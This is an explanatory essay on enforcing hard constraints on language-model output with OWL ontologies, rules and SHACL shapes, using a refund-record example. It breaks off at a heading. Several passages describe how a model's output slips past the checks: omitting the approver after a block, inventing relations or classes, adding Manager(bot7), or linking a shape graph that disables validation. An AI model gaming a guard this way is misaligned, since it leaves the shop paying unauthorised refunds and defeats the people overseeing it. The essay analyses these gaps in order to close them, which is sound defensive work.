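# Enforcing hard constraints on learned models with ontologies and rules: open-world and closed-world reasoning

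## Ontologies, rules and what a missing fact means

In computer science, an ontology is a set of general statements, written in a formal language, about the kinds of things in a domain and how they relate, such as "Every manager is an employee". A program called a reasoner combines these statements with facts about particular people or payments, and works out what follows or finds that they cannot all be true. These tools were developed alongside databases and the web. Some researchers now apply them to the outputs of machine-learned models, hoping to stop any output that breaks a rule before somebody acts on it.

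Records are nearly always incomplete, so whether a constraint can be enforced depends a good deal on how the reasoner treats missing facts. Under open-world reasoning, an unstated fact may be true or false, while closed-world reasoning treats any fact that cannot be derived as false. The same rule applied to the same record can therefore give opposite results under the two approaches.

### Why check a model from outside

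A classifier returns a score for each label, and a language model returns a string, perhaps a form with its fields filled in. Before the rules can be applied, a program has to translate these outputs into the symbols the rules use, a step called grounding. Grounding can go wrong, but we will assume for now that it is correct.

In an example from *To Neuro-Symbolic Classification and Beyond* (Lazzari, Presutti and Vergari, 2026), a network reads artists' biographies and predicts who influenced whom. One sentence mentions two bands, Fugazi and The Smiths, together with Dischord Records, a music label. Because the sentence is ambiguous, the network may put some probability (0.34 in the example) on Dischord Records having influenced The Smiths, even though only artists can influence artists and no artist is a label. More training data might fix this, but specialised domains tend to have little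 data, and a good record on past sentences doesn't guarantee a correct prediction on the next one. Stating the two rules as axioms, and adding the fact that Dischord Records is a label, excludes the prediction however the sentence is worded.

Lazzari and colleagues also distinguish hard constraints, which guarantee consistent predictions, from soft ones, which push the network towards consistency during training but tolerate exceptions. Soft constraints make sense when the background knowledge is imprecise. If the output moves money, the constraint has to be hard because even occasional exceptions must be prevented.

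### Classes, relations, axioms and facts

Description logic is a family of formal languages for stating how classes and relations connect. *An Introduction to Symbolic Artificial Intelligence Applied to Multimedia* (Lima, Costa and Moreno, 2019) builds it from names for individuals (kubrick), classes (Director) and relations between two individuals (directs). Specialists often say "concept" for class and "role" for relation.

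With these names one can write facts about particular things, such as Director(kubrick) or directs(kubrick, space-odyssey), which together form the ABox. One can also write general axioms, which form the TBox. For example, Director ⊑ Person means that every director is a person. Lima and colleagues use "ontology" for the ABox and TBox together, while Lazzari and colleagues use it only for the TBox. The narrower usage is more convenient when a person writes the axioms and a model supplies the facts.

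Complex classes are built from simpler ones. ¬C contains everything that is not in C. ∃directs.Film contains everything that directs at least one film, and ≤1 directs.Film contains everything that directs at most one. ∀directs.Film contains everything that directs *only* films, which includes people who have never directed anything, because they have directed nothing that isn't a film. To require that a person directs something and that everything they direct is a film, one has to state both conditions.

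The Web Ontology Language (OWL) is the standard format for exchanging such ontologies. OWL 2 DL is essentially the description logic SROIQ in a syntax suited to the web. OWL keeps the term "class" but uses "object property" for a relation.

Some policies need more than this. For example, a company might want to hold any refund above 500 euros for which it cannot derive a supervisor's signature. That requires arithmetic and a conclusion that depends on the *failure* to derive something else. Lima and colleagues give both as reasons for adding rules to a description logic. These rules are usually Horn clauses, which commonly take the form "if this and this, then that", with a single conclusion and no "or". The programming languages Prolog and Datalog use such rules.

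### From names to consequences

A name is just a string until an *interpretation* fixes what it refers to. An interpretation picks a non-empty set of things, the domain, then assigns a thing to each individual name, a set of things to each class name and a set of pairs to each relation name. Lima and colleagues show how free this choice is. Director(kubrick) is true if "kubrick" refers to Stanley Kubrick and "Director" to film directors, but false if "kubrick" refers to the number 37 and "Director" to the even numbers.

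In logic, a *model* is an interpretation that makes every axiom and every fact true. (This sense is unrelated to a learned model.) For example, given the fact Director(kubrick) and the axiom Director ⊑ Person, one model has a domain with a single element, which "kubrick" names and which belongs to both classes. If Person were empty instead, the interpretation would violate the axiom and would not be a model.

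Axioms and facts are *consistent* if they have at least one model. The prediction that the record label Dischord Records influenced The Smiths makes them inconsistent. Under the axiom that only artists influence anyone, the prediction implies that Dischord Records is an artist. But it is recorded as a label, and under a second axiom nothing can be both. No interpretation satisfies the prediction, the recorded fact and the two axioms together, and removing any one of the four would remove this contradiction.

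A statement is *entailed* if it is true in every model. Suppose de-niro is a director, every director directs something, and directing a thing implies liking it. Then de-niro likes something, although no fact names the film. Showing that a statement is *not* entailed is usually easier, because it takes only one model in which the statement is false. Lima and colleagues show that their own film ontology does not entail "every actor is a person" by giving a model with an actor outside the class Person, which no axiom in the ontology excludes.

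Under this definition, an inconsistent set of axioms and facts entails every statement, because it has no models and every statement is vacuously true in all of them. A program that checks whether such a set entails that a payment is authorised will find that it does, and will also find that it entails that the payment is not authorised. Any safety check therefore has to test for consistency before it tests for entailment.

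### Open and closed worlds

*On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) is the classic statement of the open-world and closed-world assumptions. An airline's database lists the flights that exist. If it has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 between Vancouver and Toulouse, anyone using it concludes that the flight does not connect the two cities, although in ordinary logic this does not follow from the missing entry.

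Reiter illustrates the difference with four teachers (a, b, c, d) and three students (A, B, C). The database records that a teaches A and B, b teaches B, and c teaches C. If we ask who does not teach B, the natural answer is c and d. The open-world answer is the empty list, because nothing in the database proves that c or d does not teach B. Getting the natural answer by ordinary proof would require adding eight negative facts to the four positive ones, and in a database of realistic size, negative facts far outnumber positive ones.

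So the closed-world assumption adds them implicitly. For a database DB, take every basic fact P(c) without a proof and assume its negation:

$$N = \{\neg P(c) : DB \nvdash P(c)\}$$

The symbol ⊬ means "does not prove". A closed-world answer is then whatever follows from DB and N together. A fact doesn't have to be recorded, as long as it can be *derived*. For example, if every supplier of a part also supplies its subparts, and Acme supplies a part, then Acme counts as a supplier of that part's subparts even if no inventory entry pairs Acme with them.

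Reiter acknowledged that the closed-world convention "presumes total knowledge about the domain being represented", but he thought the presumption warranted for most applications. It is easy to accept for a flight table, which an airline has every reason to keep complete. It is much less obvious for a form that a language model filled in from an email, where an empty field may mean that there was nothing to enter or that the model skipped it.

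Closed-world conclusions are also provisional. In ordinary logic, a new fact can add conclusions but never remove one. Under the closed-world assumption, recording that c teaches B removes the earlier conclusion that c does not. Logicians call such reasoning non-monotonic. A decision to allow something because no objection could be derived may therefore lose its support when new facts are recorded.

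Programs usually implement closed-world reasoning through *negation as failure*. In Clark's formulation (*Negation as Failure*, 1978), a program may infer not-P if every possible proof of P fails. Clark justified this rule by showing that every negated fact it produces follows from a "completed" database, roughly one that treats the listed ways for a relation to hold as the only ways.

The choice of language therefore tends to settle whether a system uses open-world or closed-world reasoning before anyone has discussed it. Doing and Wisnesky (2024) point out in *Towards A More Reasonable Semantic Web* that description logic and OWL are open-world, while Prolog and Datalog users know the closed world as negation as failure. A description logic can still close a single class by listing its members, and some specialised description logics support closed-world reasoning directly.

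### Closing everything can produce a contradiction

Reiter shows that applying the closed-world assumption to a consistent set of statements can produce a contradiction. If a database contains only "A or B", neither A nor B follows from it, so the closed-world assumption adds both "not A" and "not B". Together these contradict "A or B", and every statement follows from a contradiction.

This also happens in ordinary databases. Another of Reiter's examples has four people, two cities and a rule that everyone is in one city or the other. The database records where only two of them are. Open-world reasoning gives the sensible answer that the third person is in one of the two cities. Closing the database implies that the person is in neither, which contradicts the rule and makes the database inconsistent.

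The trouble comes from the "or". Reiter proved that a consistent database of Horn clauses stays consistent when closed, but "A or B" is not a Horn clause because it has two positive parts. Another theorem shows that in a consistent Horn database, purely negative clauses, which express prohibitions such as "nothing is both X and Y", do not affect any closed-world answer. They are useful only for checking whether the data are acceptable.

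Later authors weakened the assumption to avoid the contradiction. *Answering Non-Monotonic Queries in Relational Data Exchange* (2011) treats Reiter's version as the common one for relational databases and discusses several successors, including Minker's generalised closed-world assumption. Under Minker's version, a fact is not assumed false while it remains a possible alternative in some "or". Given "A or B", both A and B therefore stay undecided, and a program that needs a yes or no about either still has no answer.

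### Different names, different things

Databases also make two assumptions that people often group with the closed-world assumption, though Reiter (1981) lists them separately in *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory*. *Domain closure* means that the individuals in the database are the only ones there are. The *unique name assumption* means that different names refer to different things.

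OWL makes neither assumption. *A Knowledge Engineering Primer* (2023) gives a standard example. Let has_father be a relation that allows one value per person, and record that Ola's father is Jan and that Ola's father is Marcin. The reasoner infers that Jan and Marcin are the same man rather than reporting an error. This is reasonable on the web, where anyone can call anything by any name. Madame Curie and Maria Skłodowska-Curie, for example, are one person. *Goal-Driven Query Answering over First- and Second-Order Dependencies with Equality* (2024) notes that databases, unlike first-order logic, treat an attempt to equate two constants as a contradiction. To get that result in OWL, one has to state explicitly that Jan and Marcin are different individuals. A description logic can also be used with the assumption that names are unique, as Lazzari and colleagues do.

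Domain closure, the assumption that the recorded individuals are all there are, brings back the "A or B" problem. Suppose every director directs something, kubrick is a director, and no film of his is on record. Under domain closure, "kubrick directs something" amounts to a long "or" over every recorded individual. If we also close the relation *directs*, we deny each alternative.

### The refund records

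Suppose a shop uses a language model to read customers' emails and fill in refund records. The shop's ontology has the classes Refund, Manager, Chatbot and Account, the relations approvedBy and paidTo, and four axioms.

| In words | Description logic | First-order logic |
|---|---|---|
| Every refund has some manager as approver | Refund ⊑ ∃approvedBy.Manager | Refund(x) → there is a y with approvedBy(x, y) and Manager(y) |
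| Whatever approves is a manager | ⊤ ⊑ ∀approvedBy.Manager | approvedBy(x, y) → Manager(y) |
| A refund goes to at most one account | Refund ⊑ ≤1 paidTo.Account | Refund(x), paidTo(x, y), paidTo(x, z), Account(y), Account(z) → y = z |
| No chatbot is a manager | Chatbot ⊑ ¬Manager | Chatbot(x) → not Manager(x) |

The symbol ⊤ is the class of everything. The staff list supplies one more fact, Manager(dana). On four occasions the model produces the following.

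1. A refund with no approver: Refund(r1), paidTo(r1, acc1), Account(acc1).
2. A refund with bot7 as approver: Refund(r2), approvedBy(r2, bot7), paidTo(r2, acc2), Account(acc2).
3. A refund to two accounts: Refund(r3), approvedBy(r3, dana), paidTo(r3, acc3), paidTo(r3, acc4), Account(acc3), Account(acc4).
4. A complete refund with a relation that the model made up: Refund(r4), approvedBy(r4, dana), paidTo(r4, acc5), Account(acc5), waivedBy(r4, dana).

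The relation waivedBy appears in none of the axioms, and no fact in the shop's records assigns bot7 to a class. A human reader will guess from the name that bot7 is a chatbot, but a reasoner treats the name only as a string.

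## What a consistency check lets through

The simplest guard that the shop can build from its ontology blocks a refund only if the refund contradicts something. A program translates the model's record into facts, adds them to the four axioms and the staff list, and asks a reasoner whether the whole set is consistent. Write T for the axioms, A for the facts that the shop already holds and O for the facts in the output. Then the guard works like this:

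$$\text{block } O \iff T \cup A \cup O \text{ has no model}$$

All four of the shop's refunds pass.

| Refund | What the reasoner infers | A further statement that would make the guard block it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No approver | Some manager approved r1 | r1 has no approver |
| 2. bot7 approves | bot7 is a manager, and so not a chatbot | bot7 is a chatbot |
| 3. Two accounts | acc3 and acc4 are the same account | acc3 and acc4 are different |
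| 4. Made-up relation | Nothing from waivedBy | Nobody ever waives anything |

### The four refunds, step by step

A refund passes if at least one model satisfies the axioms and the recorded facts. For the refund with no recorded approver, one such model has a domain of four things: the refund r1, the account acc1, Dana, and an unnamed person. Dana and the unnamed person are in the class Manager, the class Chatbot is empty, and the unnamed person approved the refund. This model satisfies every axiom: the refund has a manager as approver, only managers approve anything, the money goes to one account, and no chatbot is a manager because there are no chatbots. The guard therefore lets the refund through.

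Unnamed things like this are ordinary in description logic. Lima and colleagues give a model of their film ontology that includes an unnamed actor whom both directors know. This actor helps satisfy an axiom that every director knows at least one actor.

If the guard queries whether some manager approved r1, the reasoner returns yes, because the first axiom makes this true in every model. A query for the manager's name returns nothing, because no single name is right in every model. Listing the managers makes the problem worse. If the shop adds that Dana is the only manager, nobody else can have approved r1, so the reasoner concludes approvedBy(r1, dana) even though the approval field is empty.

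The second refund names bot7 as approver. In description logic, the axiom "whatever approves is a manager" is a premise for inference. Since bot7 approved something, bot7 is a manager, and since no chatbot is a manager, bot7 is not a chatbot. The axiom does not stop an approver who is missing from the list of managers, as a programmer might expect a type check to do.

If Chatbot(bot7) is recorded before the check runs, the guard rejects the refund, because bot7 would have to be in two classes that share no members. If the shop saves each accepted refund among its facts and somebody records Chatbot(bot7) a day too late, the money has already gone and the stored facts become inconsistent. The guard then blocks every later refund, valid or not, until somebody removes one of the conflicting statements.

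With the third refund, the reasoner concludes that acc3 and acc4 are two names for one account, and it applies everything known about either name to both. If the customer owns acc3 and a stranger owns acc4, it concludes that they own the same account. If the shop states that the accounts differ, the guard blocks the refund. OWL lets the shop declare a whole list of names distinct in one statement, but a program has to add each new account to the list. Under the unique name assumption, the guard blocks the refund without any such statement. Storing account numbers as data values also works, because the reasoner already treats different numbers as distinct.

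The made-up relation waivedBy appears in no axiom, so an interpretation may assign it any pairs. An axiom that makes the relation empty would ban it, but the shop would have to guess the name first. OWL has no axiom that bans all unlisted relations.

A spelling mistake gets through in the same way and can do more harm. Suppose the shop has recorded that bot7 is a chatbot, and the model writes aprovedBy(r2, bot7) with one "p". No axiom covers the misspelt relation, so the reasoner never infers that bot7 is a manager and finds no contradiction. It treats r2 like any other refund with no recorded approver. A program that checks the output against a list of permitted names before the reasoner runs would catch both the invented relation and the misspelt one.

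### What it takes to get a contradiction

The prediction that Dischord Records influenced The Smiths does fail a consistency check, although its axioms look much like the shop's. The difference is that Dischord Records is already recorded as a label, because Lazzari and colleagues assume that Wikidata, a public knowledge graph, supplies background knowledge about every entity in their texts. Without that record, the reasoner would have inferred that Dischord Records was an artist and accepted the prediction, just as it accepts bot7.

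A survey of reasoning with contradictory data, Nentidis, Akasiadis and colleagues (2025), in *Dealing with Inconsistency for Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs*, has an example that shows how many pieces have to be in place. Robby is a robot and Bob is a person. An extraction program makes an error and records that Bob belongs to Robby. The reasoner can derive a contradiction from four statements:

- Nothing is both equipment and a person.
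- Only equipment belongs to anybody.
- Bob is a person.
- Bob belongs to Robby.

The survey calls such a set an explanation if it is inconsistent and no smaller part of it is. Without the first statement, the reasoner treats Bob as both a person and a piece of equipment. Removing Bob's type also eliminates this explanation, but the example still contains a second one, which involves Robby's type.

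A guard that only tests consistency blocks an output when every member of at least one explanation is present. Whoever writes the ontology has to declare which classes are disjoint, and somebody has to record which classes each thing belongs to. If either forgets, the guard accepts more outputs without raising an error.

Testing consistency can be very slow in the worst case, so people working with large graphs use faster approximations, which can let even more errors through. Nentidis and colleagues describe a method by Tran and others that collects the facts mentioning each individual and checks each collection separately. Suppose the record includes the facts that Bobby belongs to Robby and that Bobby is Bob. The method then misses the conflict with Bob being a person, because no single collection contains all the facts involved. Another approach is to train a classifier to predict whether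 a set of facts is consistent, which reaches up to 96% accuracy on some datasets. That may be accurate enough for cleaning data, but not for enforcing a hard constraint.

### Passing by saying less

Better axioms would help with bot7 and with the two accounts. They would not help with the missing approver, and the reason is general:

1. A model of a set of statements makes every statement in the set true.
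2. It therefore makes every statement in any subset true, so it is also a model of the subset.
3. So every subset of a consistent set is consistent.
4. The guard blocks only inconsistent sets. If it accepts an output O, it also accepts any output that contains only some of the facts in O.

A complete and properly approved refund that passes the consistency check still passes if the approver, the account, or both are deleted. The check can never block an output for leaving something out, whatever axioms it uses. A stricter ontology blocks more outputs, but always for something they contain. Even an empty output passes if the shop's own axioms and facts are consistent.

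A learned model can end up using this gap without intending to cheat. Suppose the shop has recorded that bot7 is a chatbot, so the guard blocks the second refund and the system asks the model to try again. The model should find a manager to approve the refund, but a shorter response is to leave out the approver. The refund then passes, as the first one did. If training rewards outputs for getting past the guard, it rewards both responses equally.

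Automatic repair can have the same effect. Nentidis and colleagues report that most methods for repairing contradictory facts delete some of them. Under a common definition, a repair is a consistent subset of the original statements, and restoring any deleted statement would bring back a contradiction. Deleting only approvedBy(r2, bot7) meets this definition, but the refund then goes out with no approver on record.

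Deleting a statement can also remove a contradiction while leaving its cause in place. *A Theory of Interactive Debugging of Knowledge Bases in Monotonic Logics* (2016) gives an example with five statements: a person is a researcher if and only if everything they write is a paper; everyone who writes something is a researcher; all secretaries are general employees; no general employee is a researcher; and Pam is a secretary.

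The first two statements together imply that everyone is a researcher, because a person who writes nothing has written nothing that isn't a paper. This contradicts the other three. Deleting any one of the five restores consistency, but if the deleted statement is that Pam is a secretary, the remaining four still imply that everyone is a researcher. The second statement is probably the mistake, since students write homework without being researchers, but a consistency check gives no reason to delete it rather than any of the others.

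The subset argument assumes that an empty field produces no fact. The program that translates the record could instead write "r1 has no approver" whenever the field is empty. This contradicts the first axiom, so the guard blocks the refund. The incomplete record now contains a statement that the complete one lacks, so it is no longer a subset. But treating an empty field as "none" is a closed-world assumption, and here a programmer has made it in the translation code, where nobody reading the ontology will see it.

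### Why SWRL rules cannot react to a missing fact

It is natural to try adding rules. The Semantic Web Rule Language (SWRL) is, as Lima and colleagues put it, essentially a combination of Datalog and OWL. For example, the following rule holds any refund that a trainee approved:

$$\text{Refund}(x) \wedge \text{approvedBy}(x, y) \wedge \text{Trainee}(y) \rightarrow \text{Held}(x)$$

SWRL can also compare numbers, so it can pick out refunds above 500 euros, but it cannot express the rest of the policy, which is to hold any such refund if the system *fails* to derive a supervisor's signature for it.

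SWRL rules cannot use a missing approver as grounds for holding a refund. They are Horn clauses with the same open-world semantics as OWL, so adding facts never removes a conclusion. If a set of these rules derives Held(r1) for the first refund when no approver is recorded, it will still derive Held(r1) after approvedBy(r1, dana) is added, because every premise it used is still there.

Adding a negation to the rule's condition doesn't help either. Suppose a rule uses the class of things that have no manager as approver, ¬∃approvedBy.Manager, and puts every refund in that class on hold. The rule fires on r1 only if r1 is in the class in every model. The shop's first axiom puts every refund outside the class, so the rule doesn't fire. Without that axiom, r1 is in the class in some models but not in others, so the rule still doesn't fire.

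Published systems tend to use SWRL to add conclusions, a job it suits. *On the Potential of Logic and Reasoning in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Herron, Jiménez-Ruiz and Weyde, 2025) describes a system for vineyards in which sensors measure the local climate and the reasoner infers which diseases and pests are a risk. In another system, for robot-assisted surgery, one network recognises the current step of an operation and a second predicts the next. The ontology and rules then supply the phase of the operation, the instruments in use and the actions to take. In both systems, the rules start from sensor readings or network outputs.

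Datalog rules can look almost identical but behave quite differently. One rule that Herron and colleagues propose adds a closed-world check to an open-world ontology. It reports a violation if X wears something and *not* WearCapableThing(X). The "not" is negation as failure, so the rule fires when X wears something and the program cannot derive that X is able to wear things.

### What open-world inference is good for

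OWL's designers built it to draw conclusions from incomplete data, and these inferences are all reasonable for that purpose. If a customer writes "my store manager approved it", we know that there is an approver but not who it is, and an unnamed manager represents exactly that. If a new manager is missing from the staff list, the approval itself is evidence of their job. Two names often refer to the same thing. Rejecting such records would discard true information because it is incomplete.

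Herron and colleagues demonstrate this benefit on VRD, a dataset of everyday photographs in which annotators marked only some of the relationships in each picture, such as "person ride elephant". They wrote an ontology for the dataset in which, for instance, anything that sits under an object is also under it and below it. Reasoning with this ontology multiplied the average number of relationships per training image by 2.5.

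A closed-world reading would have counted all those additional relationships as false. It would also penalise a network for some correct predictions during training, because some types of relationship occur in both the training and the test photographs but the annotators marked them only in the test photographs.

This defence seems right to me as far as descriptions of the world go, but a guard has a different job.

 

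If "Every refund has some manager as approver" describes what happens in the shop, a reasoner can use it to infer an approver that the record omits. The shop wants a condition on the record itself, so that no refund is paid until the record names a manager. A wrongly inferred approver would also lead the shop to pay out money, whereas a wrongly inferred relationship in a photograph adds some noise to the training data.

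### Consistency checks on the output of neural networks

Herron and colleagues also propose using their ontology to reject predictions. One network detects the objects in a photograph, and a second predicts how they are related. A program inserts each prediction into a knowledge graph. The software that stores the graph runs a reasoner at every insertion and rejects any prediction that creates a contradiction. During training, a rejection adds to the network's loss, the error score that training is meant to reduce. After training, the system drops the rejected prediction.

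In their example, a model predicts that a dog is wearing a surfboard. The ontology allows dogs to wear things, but it classes surfboards as non-wearable. Another axiom says that anything worn is wearable, so the reasoner infers that the surfboard is also wearable. The ontology declares the two classes disjoint, so the software rejects the prediction as inconsistent. If the ontology did not class surfboards as non-wearable, the reasoner would simply infer that this one was wearable, and the prediction would pass.

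Ontologies can express such prohibitions compactly. An earlier approach needed almost 200 separate formulas to specify which of the dataset's 100 kinds of object cannot wear things or be worn. In OWL, two axioms are enough once the class hierarchy is in place. ROAD-R, a dataset of driving videos, has 243 logical constraints on its labels. Of these, 45 rule out an agent being two kinds of thing at once, such as a car and a bus, and 66 do the same for locations. Herron and colleagues show that two OWL statements can replace each group.

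All of these constraints forbid combinations, which a consistency check is good at detecting. The photographs are also an easier case than the refunds because the detector gives every object a class, so an unclassified object like bot7 is much less likely. The subset argument still applies, so a network that predicts no relationships would pass every check.

It is less clear how well this works in practice. In their position article, Herron and colleagues did not measure how many bad predictions their filter removes. The 2.5-fold increase in annotations is evidence for inference, not for rejecting bad predictions. They also found few earlier systems to learn from. A mapping study by Breit and others (2023) covered 476 papers combining machine learning with semantic web technology, and only 20 mentioned using reasoning to infer knowledge. Herron and colleagues tracked down 17 of the 20, and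 five of those used OWL reasoning.

More recent systems do filter a network's proposals. *A Scoping Review of Neurosymbolic Reasoning over Ontologies and Knowledge Graphs*, by Loesch, Dumontier and Celebi, describes examples among 63 studies found in searches up to February 2026. In Poderoso, a network proposes new facts and a symbolic module filters them or adds to them. KOSMOS filters predictions about lung cancer with symbolic constraints such as SHACL shapes, which check the data as recorded. The review lists ranking scores for both systems, which measure how near the top the correct answers come. These scores don't measure how many forbidden predictions got past the filter, and the review criticises the field for testing logical correctness too little.

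A system by Boulakbech and Wannous comes closer to the shop's situation. A language model proposes facts for a tourism knowledge graph, a symbolic layer validates them against the ontology, and people oversee decisions to extend it. Its evaluation includes the share of proposals that satisfy the constraints and also recall, the share of correct facts that the system finds. If a constraint check looks only for contradictions, a model can raise its satisfaction rate by proposing fewer facts, so that rate means little without recall.

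## Constraints as checks on what is recorded

The shop needs a different kind of check to block a refund because information is missing. Database designers call this an integrity constraint, which is a condition that the recorded facts must meet. A program that checks the constraint only reports whether the facts meet it, and adds nothing to the record.

### Two readings of one sentence

"Every refund has an approver" can be true as a claim about the world even when a refund's approval field is empty, because a manager may have approved the refund without anyone recording the name. An empty field violates the same sentence when it is used as a requirement on the record, whether or not a manager approved the refund.

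In *Integrity Constraints in OWL*, Tao, Sirin and colleagues (2010) describe the same problem in a product inventory, where an OWL reasoner accepts a product with no recorded producer and merges two recorded producers into one. They propose a second way to read such axioms, based on Reiter's later argument that integrity constraints concern what a database "knows".

Here, a statement is "known" if the stored facts and axioms entail it, and logicians write **K** in front of a statement to say that it is known. Suppose a database contains only "A or B". The database doesn't settle whether A is true, but A is definitely not known, and neither is B. This causes no contradiction, since one can know that one of two things is true without knowing which. Reiter's original closed-world assumption made the same database inconsistent, because it treated any statement that was not known as false.

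With K, the two readings of the shop's rule look like this:

$$\text{World:}\quad \text{Refund}(x) \rightarrow \exists y\,(\text{approvedBy}(x,y) \wedge \text{Manager}(y))$$

$$\text{Record:}\quad \mathbf{K}\,\text{Refund}(x) \rightarrow \exists y\,(\mathbf{K}\,\text{approvedBy}(x,y) \wedge \mathbf{K}\,\text{Manager}(y))$$

In the second formula, x and y stand only for named individuals. If x is known to be a refund, there must be a particular y who is known to have approved it and known to be a manager. If K came before "there is a y", it would be enough to know that some manager or other approved the refund. The shop's first axiom already guarantees that for every refund, so the constraint could never fail.

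Tao and colleagues give an example in which the database states that a product's producer is either m1 or m2. Their reading rejects the product because neither company is known to be the producer. They say that an earlier proposal by Motik, Horrocks and Sattler accepts it, because the product has a named producer in every situation the proposal considers.

A program can check the demand by searching for counterexamples. Tao and colleagues translate each constraint into a database query, which for the shop's rule would be:

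$$\text{Refund}(x) \wedge \textit{not}\,(\text{approvedBy}(x,y) \wedge \text{Manager}(y))$$

The *not* is negation as failure, so the query returns every refund for which the search finds no manager as approver. The record passes if the query returns nothing.

### Axioms evaluated over one complete situation

The shop doesn't have to rewrite its axioms to get this effect. Patel-Schneider (2014), in *Using Description Logics for RDF Constraint Checking and Closed-World Recognition*, keeps the syntax of description logic and changes only how a program evaluates it. The data are in RDF, the web's standard data format, which stores each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. A program builds a single interpretation from these triples:

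1. The domain contains the things that the triples mention and nothing else.
2. Each name refers to itself, so different names always refer to different things.
3. Each class contains its recorded members and nothing else.
4. Each relation contains its recorded pairs and nothing else.

The program then checks whether the axioms are true in this one interpretation. For the first refund, r1 is in the class Refund, but no pair in approvedBy begins with r1, so the axiom Refund ⊑ ∃approvedBy.Manager is false. In the consistency check, an unnamed manager satisfied this axiom, but the domain here has no unnamed people.

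This check is also much easier to compute than entailment, which involves every possible model. Patel-Schneider shows that it takes polynomial time for most description logics, including OWL, and that a program can do it with ordinary queries in SPARQL, the query language for RDF.

A record can satisfy a constraint without entailing it. If the data list one name for John, then "every person has at most one name" is true in the interpretation, but it doesn't follow from the data, since John may have other names that nobody recorded. Passing the check therefore shows that the record satisfies the constraint, but John himself may still violate it.

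Patel-Schneider's main example, a small university database, shows how missing facts can make constraint checks give wrong results. One constraint requires graduate students to enrol at research organisations. It fails because John is enrolled at Reindeer Poly, which the data don't describe as a research organisation. Another constraint allows each faculty member to be affiliated with at most one research organisation. Len is affiliated with SUNY Orange, which is recorded as a research organisation, and with Reindeer Poly. This constraint passes because Reindeer Poly isn't counted. If Reindeer Poly is in fact a research organisation, both results are wrong, since John meets the first constraint and Len violates the second.

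Closed-world checking rejects a record for a missing fact only when the constraint requires that fact. When the constraint forbids something, a missing fact can let the record pass. For example, because nobody at the shop has recorded what bot7 is, the rule "The approver must not be a chatbot" accepts bot7 as an approver, while "The approver must be a manager" rejects it.

The second rule works as a check only if no reasoner has already used it as an axiom. If inference runs first, the reasoner concludes that bot7, the approver, is a manager, and the check passes. Patel-Schneider suggests moving such statements out of the ontology and into the constraints. In the university example, this shows that nobody had recorded Susan as a student or Reindeer Poly as a university, and that both facts had been inferred.

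The method also needs the facts to have a single completion. Plain triples always have one, but OWL axioms can imply a disjunction, which leaves several candidate interpretations. Someone must then decide which of these the constraints should hold in.

### Shapes and their targets

SHACL, the Shapes Constraint Language, is the standard language for such checks on RDF data. W3C, the web's main standards body, adopted it in 2017, and *SHACL 1.2 Core* (2026) is a working draft of the next version.

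A SHACL validator takes a graph of data and a graph of shapes. Each shape has *targets*, such as all recorded members of a class, and a list of conditions. The validator tests every target against the conditions and reports any violations. *SHACL* (2021), an article on the language's logic, treats a shape as a description-logic expression that defines a set of things, so a target passes if it is in that set.

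*SHACL validation in the presence of ontologies* (Oudshoorn, Ortiz and Šimkus, 2026) defines these sets over an interpretation that, much like Patel-Schneider's, contains only the recorded facts. In the parts that matter for the shop, given below, φ and ψ are shape expressions and r is a relation.

| Expression | What satisfies it |
|---|---|
| A | Everything on record as a member of class A |
| φ ∧ ψ | Everything that satisfies both φ and ψ |
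| ¬φ | Everything that does not satisfy φ |
| ∃≥n r.φ | Everything with at least n recorded r-values that satisfy φ |
| closed(R) | Everything with no recorded value for any relation outside the list R |

The expression ∃≥1 approvedBy.⊤ sets a minimum count of 1 for approvedBy. Negating a minimum count gives a maximum count, so ¬∃≥2 paidTo.⊤ ("not at least two") means "at most one paidTo value". The validator counts names, so it treats acc3 and acc4 as two values.

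In SHACL's own notation, a shape for refunds could look like this:

```
ex:RefundShape a sh:NodeShape ;
  sh:targetClass ex:Refund ;
  sh:property [
    sh:path ex:approvedBy ;
    sh:minCount 1 ;
    sh:class ex:Manager
  ] ;
  sh:property [
    sh:path ex:paidTo ;
    sh:maxCount 1
  ] .
```

The target is every recorded refund. The first block requires at least one approver and every approver to be a manager, and the second allows at most one destination for the money. The results for the shop's four refunds follow.

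| Refund | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No approver | Fails | approvedBy has no value, and the minimum is one |
| 2. bot7 approves | Fails | The data do not list bot7 as a manager |
| 3. Two accounts | Fails | paidTo has two values, and the maximum is one |
| 4. Made-up relation | Passes | The shape has no condition on waivedBy |

The misspelt relation aprovedBy, which passed the consistency check, now fails too. The validator finds no value for approvedBy and reports a violation.

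The second result no longer holds if the model's output contains the fact Manager(bot7). The validator looks up class membership in the data graph, where the guard has to put both the staff list and the output, so it finds that fact and accepts the refund. To prevent this, the shop can delete any class facts about approvers from the output before the check. It can also replace the sh:class line with a list of permitted approvers, sh:in ( ex:dana ), which the model cannot change because it is part of the shapes.

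### What a shape does not examine

The fourth refund passes because a shape tests only its targets, and only the relations that its conditions mention. To catch waivedBy, the shop can *close* the shape by adding two lines:

```
  sh:closed true ;
  sh:ignoredProperties ( rdf:type )
```

If a triple about a refund uses any relation other than approvedBy or paidTo, the validator now reports it, so the fourth refund fails. The second line exempts rdf:type because RDF stores class membership as a relation too. Refund(r4) is the triple "r4, rdf:type, Refund", so every refund would fail without the exemption.

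That exemption lets invented classes through. If the model adds that r4 is a PreApprovedRefund, a class that doesn't exist, the closed shape accepts the statement because it permits rdf:type with any value. The shop can prevent this by adding a condition on rdf:type that lists the classes a refund may have.

The W3C draft adds a second way to close a shape, sh:ByTypes, which saves shape writers from repeating long lists of permitted relations. The validator collects these relations from the shapes for all of a thing's recorded classes. This makes the shape a weaker guard, because a model can add permitted relations by assigning the thing another class. If the shop had a Coupon class whose shape mentions waivedBy, recording r4 as a coupon as well as a refund would make waivedBy acceptable again.

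There is a bigger gap if the model omits Refund(r1) and writes only paidTo(r1, acc1). The shape targets only recorded refunds, so the validator never tests r1, and the output again passes because it omits a fact. The shop could make everything with a paidTo value a target, or its program could give r1 to the validator directly, which W3C's rules allow. The payment program must also refuse to pay anything the validator hasn't tested.

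The data can affect which shapes apply. Under the W3C draft, a data graph may contain links to further shape graphs, which a validator should normally include. One shape graph can also switch off a shape from another. In principle, an output could disable the refund check by linking to an outside graph that switches it off, so a guard should fix its shapes in advance and remove such links from the output.

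### A test with fabricated terms

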